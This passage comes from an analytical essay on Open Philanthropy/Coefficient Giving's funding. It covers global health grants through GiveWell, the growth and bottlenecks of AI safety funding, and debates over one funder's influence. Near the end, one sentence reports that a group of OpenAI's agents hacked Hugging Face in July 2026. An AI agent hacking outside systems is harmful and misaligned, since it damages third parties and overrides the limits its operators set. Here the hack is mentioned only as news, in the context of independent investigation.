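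Coefficient chose GiveWell because it could pass on large sums there with few extra staff, and because GiveWell's bar for funding was higher than its own. In July Coefficient converted its new bar to about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell was still funding only grants at 6 times or better. By that conversion, GiveWell was turning down grants that Coefficient would have accepted, so Coefficient could do more good by sending it more money. Coefficient used to make the malaria grants itself on GiveWell's recommendation. Now GiveWell will receive the $2 billion for malaria and make the grants, beginning with a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes.

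None of these announcements gives a current percentage for either portfolio. The 70/30 split may not hold in 2026, since AI and biosecurity grants were also growing fast.

### Objections to the surge

The critics who responded to the July commitment mostly expected it to do a great deal of good, but they worried about its effect on everyone else in global health. In *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, the chief executive of Fortify Health, a charity that GiveWell has funded, argued that a funder in a hurry has to make bigger grants, and that big international charities are best placed to take them. He expected small charities with new ideas to lose out on both money and staff as a result. He also feared that monitoring would suffer. It may take up to twelve months before blood tests can show whether a flour fortification programme has reduced anaemia, and a funder under pressure to spend may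 not want to wait. He wanted Coefficient to pair the grant with money set aside for smaller organisations.

Others in the same discussion disagreed about how much GiveWell could spend well. One donor suggested that Coefficient had now covered most of GiveWell's year, so other people could give elsewhere. A GiveWell employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that many people had assumed a limit of $500 million to $600 million for 2026, and that GiveWell had roughly doubled its plans once it expected more money. The donor answered that GiveWell had granted less than it received in 2021, 2022 and 2023.

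The record so far supports both a little. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants by July, nearly as much as the $418 million GiveWell committed in all of 2025. But by 30 November Coefficient had funded only about $373 million in grants from its $1 billion commitment for the year. More than half of that was probably one grant, the $212 million that Coefficient gave the Against Malaria Foundation in August for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving 2026).

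*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* objects that AI wealth and beliefs about how soon powerful AI will arrive now determine the budget for bed nets, and that the two largest funders in effective altruism depend on the same volatile source of money. Its author works on another global health fund and disclosed the conflict of interest. Most of the expected money would come from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two companies' stock market listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. *What if the third wave is a puddle* likens the rush to prepare for this money to a bubble.

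Coefficient accepts much of this. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) treats the future money as the product of three uncertain numbers: what the assets are worth, how much of that goes to philanthropy soon, and how much of the philanthropy goes to global health and wellbeing (GHW). Errors in these numbers compound. If donors spend a tenth of Ransohoff's $370 billion each year and a tenth of that goes to GHW, GHW causes get $3.7 billion a year. If all three numbers turn out to be half as large, they get about $460 million.

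It answers that the money is as likely to be much more than expected as to be little or nothing, and that it can change course later. It also says it wants the field to depend less on any single funder, and is offering people who start or expand specialised funds from $200,000 to more than $50 million each. This partly addresses the complaint about small organisations, though the new funds would start with money from the same source.

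### Shares in AI companies, donated to buy bed nets

Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies when it thinks they can reduce catastrophic risks. On 22 October 2026, it announced that it would immediately donate any shares it gets this way to the Against Malaria Foundation. The purpose is to keep its AI policy work credibly independent, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). A funder of research on AI regulation would have a conflict of interest if it also profited from the regulated companies.

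The pledge sends money from one portfolio's work to the other's causes, but it does not reflect a judgment that malaria deserves a larger share. Coefficient picks the investments for their effect on AI and biosecurity, and the malaria charity gets whatever they turn out to be worth. They may be worth a lot or nothing, and they will not produce cash for some time. The pledge also addresses only one of the possible conflicts of interest. Coefficient gives up its stake in the companies it funds, but much of the new money it hopes to attract would still come from people who got rich from AI.

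### The choices that remain

Dividing the money has become easier as the total has grown. In his March 2026 letter, Berger reported that nearly every fund had a larger budget for the year, and he wanted staff to spend less time on marginal trade-offs and more on ambitious goals. But funding still fell well short of the opportunities, and Coefficient Giving faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

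In March 2024 Berger said Open Philanthropy expected to revisit the allocation before the end of 2026. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a published review on the scale of the one that began in 2022, although one may have taken place internally. Meanwhile, the commitments to GiveWell had fixed a large part of GHW's spending through 2028.

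## What happened to AI safety funding

Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks, including AI, rose steeply between 2019 and 2022, barely grew in 2023, and rose steeply again in 2025, when the organisation had returned to a single chief executive. This timing makes it hard to attribute most of the growth to the 2021 division.

The totals depend heavily on which grants each includes. GCR grants cover AI, biosecurity and training people to work on both. AI grants cover technical work, policy research and courses for newcomers. Technical AI safety grants pay only for research on making AI systems safe.

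| Year | GCR grants | AI grants | Technical AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | more than 7 times the 2019 total | no comparable total | about $62 million, without evaluations |
| 2023 | little growth | no comparable total | about $43 million, without evaluations |
| 2024 | about $198 million | $168 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | about $416 million | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1.15 billion | on track for over $1 billion | no separate total |

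The AI figures from 2024 onwards come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). They cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which doesn't mention policy grants, so the true totals may be higher. The GCR figures for the same years are those amounts plus biosecurity grants of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The technical figures for 2022 and 2023 come from an outsider's count and exclude evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do).

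### The grants database and its gaps

Most independent accounts start from Open Philanthropy's public grants database. In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022), Vasco Grilo adjusted the 107 grants then listed under AI risk for inflation and fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by about $9 million a year. With only seven points, the fit is loose, and a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 11% of the time. Grilo's analysis is still the best published evidence that AI grantmaking was growing before Karnofsky and Berger divided the organisation.

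A single large grant can substantially change a year's total. McAleese estimates in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (updated January 2025) that Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million in AI safety grants since 2017, or 12% of all its giving. The median grant was $257,000 and the average was $1.67 million, so a few very large grants account for much of the money. An early $30 million grant to OpenAI makes up almost a tenth of the $336 million.

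Multi-year grants add to the problem, because the funder commits the whole sum at once. In 2026 Coefficient recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together the grants add about $138 million to the year's commitments but pay for only about $58 million of work a year.

The database also generally leaves out money that other donors give on Open Philanthropy's advice, as Berger warned in March 2025. This omission makes little difference for the early years, when Good Ventures supplied nearly all the money, but by 2025 other donors were providing over $200 million across all causes.

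These gaps may partly explain why, for 2024, McAleese counted $63.6 million of AI safety grants and Coefficient later reported $168 million. McAleese aimed to measure research on risks from advanced AI, so he probably left out much of the training and career support that Coefficient includes. He also put Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023 at $46 million, which is easy to confuse with Coefficient's figure of $46 million for technical work in 2024.

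### Sevenfold growth with twice the staff

According to Berger, grantmaking for global catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff in those areas only doubled. Each staff member was handling, on average, about three and a half times as much money. In 2022 the longtermist teams used open calls for applications to find hundreds of small projects and individuals to fund.

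Growth then stopped, and after the pause that followed the collapse of FTX, the GCR teams focused more on hiring than on expanding their grants in 2023. Open Philanthropy advertised over 20 GCR roles that autumn, and in March 2024 Berger expected to fill between ten and fifteen. He thought the organisation had hired too slowly to take advantage of many of the opportunities that public interest in AI created.

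Technical research did worse than the portfolio as a whole. The *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted in October 2024, sorted the AI grants into policy and non-policy work, mostly by title. Excluding evaluations, it found $62.1 million of non-policy grants in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, and projected $10.8 million for 2024, 83% less than in 2022. By the time it was posted, Open Philanthropy had made $28 million of technical grants that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The analysis criticized such work on the grounds that it would show when frightening systems had arrived but do nothing to prevent them.

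The projection was probably too pessimistic. Open Philanthropy made $46 million of technical grants in 2024, of which roughly $25 million went to benchmarks for AI agents. Funding for everything else was about $21 million, down about two-thirds since 2022 if the two sets of categories match.

### Why technical spending was slow in 2024

Berger estimated that technical spending was still roughly $50 million in 2024, and said Open Philanthropy had been "too slow" that year and was now "playing catchup". He attributed this mainly to difficulty hiring qualified senior people and disappointing results from past technical grants. On the second point, he thought staff had been slow to notice that better AI models were making technical research more productive, because researchers could now run experiments on systems capable enough to show some of the behaviour they were worried about.

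Open Philanthropy had a severe hiring problem. Ajeya Cotra began making technical grants in November 2022, and for a time she was the only person there who worked mainly on funding technical research. In 2024 she decided to focus on tracking AI capabilities. A search for a senior outsider with technical experience failed, and Peter Favaloro took over late that year. No one was clearly responsible for security, even though Open Philanthropy had recognised early on that someone might steal a powerful model.

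Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical funding. But he added that when his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. A larger team might have helped create such projects, though probably not quickly enough to change the 2024 total much.

Berger also wrote in Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter that he had been glad his colleagues worked on AI risk but was "initially skeptical that this work was as important or tractable as they thought". At the start of each of the past few years, part of him had expected AI progress to slow down. He did not say that these doubts held back the 2024 budget, but they seem likely to have had some effect, since he was the sole chief executive that year.

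### From $46 million to $157 million, and then 2026

Favaloro's team published a detailed call for technical proposals in early 2025, planning to spend at least $40 million over a few months. The team also simplified the approval process. Technical funding for the year totaled $157 million across more than 200 grants.

Berger warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff wanted to spend time creating new organisations that could use more money later. But by May, Coefficient expected to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI during 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

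That year's total includes Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, which went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It plans to use AI to speed up both mathematical theory and experiments, and hopes either to become more confident that alignment works or to find evidence that it is hard. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* breaks the award into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and how much computing power the work needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only funder for now.

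Coefficient Giving also wants to fund new organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026), launched in September, is a call for people, including current AI company employees, to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. The project's main page gives no budget, so it cannot yet be included in any funding total.

A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first discussing the project, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster approval means good projects wait less, but it also gives staff less time to find a proposal's flaws, just as grants are getting much bigger.

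Coefficient still describes staff time as its main limit. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. He estimated that without that person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

The blogger Scott Alexander found this puzzling. He could name five organisations that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use, and he pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, hires temporary grantmakers who distribute millions after a month or two of investigation. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want money from other donors, that spending can be useful and still fall below Coefficient's bar for funding, and that his staff can't recheck every grantee every few months. The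 new hires on his team would probably spend most of their time working out what the field lacks and recruiting founders to supply it.

The shortage is real, but its size depends on what Coefficient asks grantmakers to do. Coefficient could spend faster by giving more money to existing organisations, but it has decided that some of the best opportunities need more work.

### What the 2021 division contributed

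The division might have helped AI safety by giving it its own chief executive and staff and by sparing it from direct comparison with global health, although only the chief executive was clearly new.

Open Philanthropy began making AI grants in 2015 and started treating long-term causes separately with the "buckets" of 2018. By 2019 it was funding a student side project that grew into MATS, which now trains AI safety researchers in several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff date the start of the AI programme to 2016 and say Open Philanthropy quickly became the field's main grantmaker.

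The division meant that AI safety grants were not compared with bed nets, but this probably made little difference at first either. Until 2022, Open Philanthropy had more money than good longtermist projects to spend it on. When it did compare the two portfolios, the review favoured more spending on global catastrophic risks.

A more plausible effect of the division is that Karnofsky could give AI and biosecurity his full attention in 2021, while Berger managed more than half of the organisation's staff and giving. This may have led to better grants or more of them, and GCR spending did grow fast. But the sevenfold increase was measured from 2019 to 2022, and the division came about halfway through that period. Without comparable totals for 2020 and 2021, outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth came after the division.

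At Berger's estimated growth rate of 50% a year, the supply of fundable GCR projects would multiply by about 3.4 in three years. Other causes would have to account for roughly another doubling to produce a sevenfold increase in spending. These could include rising asset prices up to the end of 2021, additional staff, and the looser standards of the period when FTX was promising enormous sums. The division may also have contributed, but its effect can't be isolated from the spending totals.

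McAleese estimated that FTX's Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX's collapse left good projects without a funder, but it also led Open Philanthropy to pause and raise its funding bar. The fall in Meta's share price reduced the money available at the same time.

The 2021 division explains the surge of 2025 and 2026 least well. By then Berger had been running the whole organisation for about two years, and in March 2025 Oehlsen added AI to the programmes she oversaw. Coefficient's stated reasons for its faster AI giving in 2026 are also unrelated to the 2021 reporting lines. It says that powerful AI may arrive sooner than it had thought, and that the field should grow before the expected wave of new donors.

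The division arguably made the slow period worse. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that he, Berger and the donors had been discussing how Open Philanthropy could run without him since 2018, and that Berger's promotion in 2021 had been "a major step in this direction". The division therefore let Karnofsky concentrate on AI but also made it easier for him to step away. He began a leave of absence in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. Berger, the remaining chief executive, had spent most of his career on the Global Health and Wellbeing side and doubted the importance of AI work. The GCR side then had no managing director until early 2024.

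That case has limits. If Berger had shared responsibility for AI from 2021, he might have been persuaded of its importance earlier, or his doubts might have restrained the grants of 2021 and 2022. Staff could also move between the two sides. Favaloro, who rebuilt technical funding, had written the 2021 framework for global health with Berger. On balance, the division probably helped slightly while Karnofsky ran the longtermist side, then left the organisation short of senior AI leadership when he stepped away. Hiring seems to have mattered more than either effect, since a shortage of grantmakers comes up in almost every account from 2024 to 2026.

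### Whether one funder has too much influence

Complaints about Open Philanthropy's power over the AI debate grew as its funding increased. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. According to Fortune (2025), he relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and FTX's Sam Bankman-Fried, and called Open Philanthropy the largest donor "by far".

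The ranking is plausible, but the $1 billion covers efforts to study existential risk from AI as well as to reduce it, so it does not measure spending on lobbying. Much of Open Philanthropy's share paid for technical research and training. The funding also does not show that the public's distrust of AI is artificial, since people may have their own reasons to dislike AI.

Campos and Schiff argue that Open Philanthropy was able to spread its strategic preferences through the whole AI safety field because it funded young researchers' training, conferences, fellowships, academic work and new organisations. Some of those preferences are contested. Critics of its $30 million grant to OpenAI, for example, believe the grant helped speed up the development of dangerous systems. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some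 influence over how seriously the company took safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which no one can observe.

Berger answered the charge of undue influence in March 2024. He welcomed hard questions about the funder's role and said he wanted more donors in the field. He also pointed out that grantees disagree profoundly about how likely catastrophes are and how to prevent them. For example, one group of researchers found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while a paper from the think tank RAND found that the models of the time did not increase the risk.

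That example shows that Open Philanthropy does not dictate results. It is weaker evidence that the field is open to every view, because a funder that wants to reduce catastrophic risk will mostly support people who think the risk deserves study, and someone who considers the subject a distraction is unlikely to apply.

More donors have entered the field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of who funds AI safety, lists about $550 million of giving in 2025. Roughly $400 million of that, a little under three-quarters, came from Coefficient. The digest's count of Coefficient's public grants is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, partly because it includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. For 2026 the digest expects about $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient, $350 million through the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from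 the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient's share would fall to around 56% even as its giving more than doubled. These estimates are rough, and they count some money twice when one fund gives to another.

New donors don't necessarily make the field more independent of the companies it studies. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that governments had struggled to keep enough staff of their own. But Stan (2026) concluded in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that if the next wave of donations comes from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, the budget for checking on those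 companies will rise and fall with their value.
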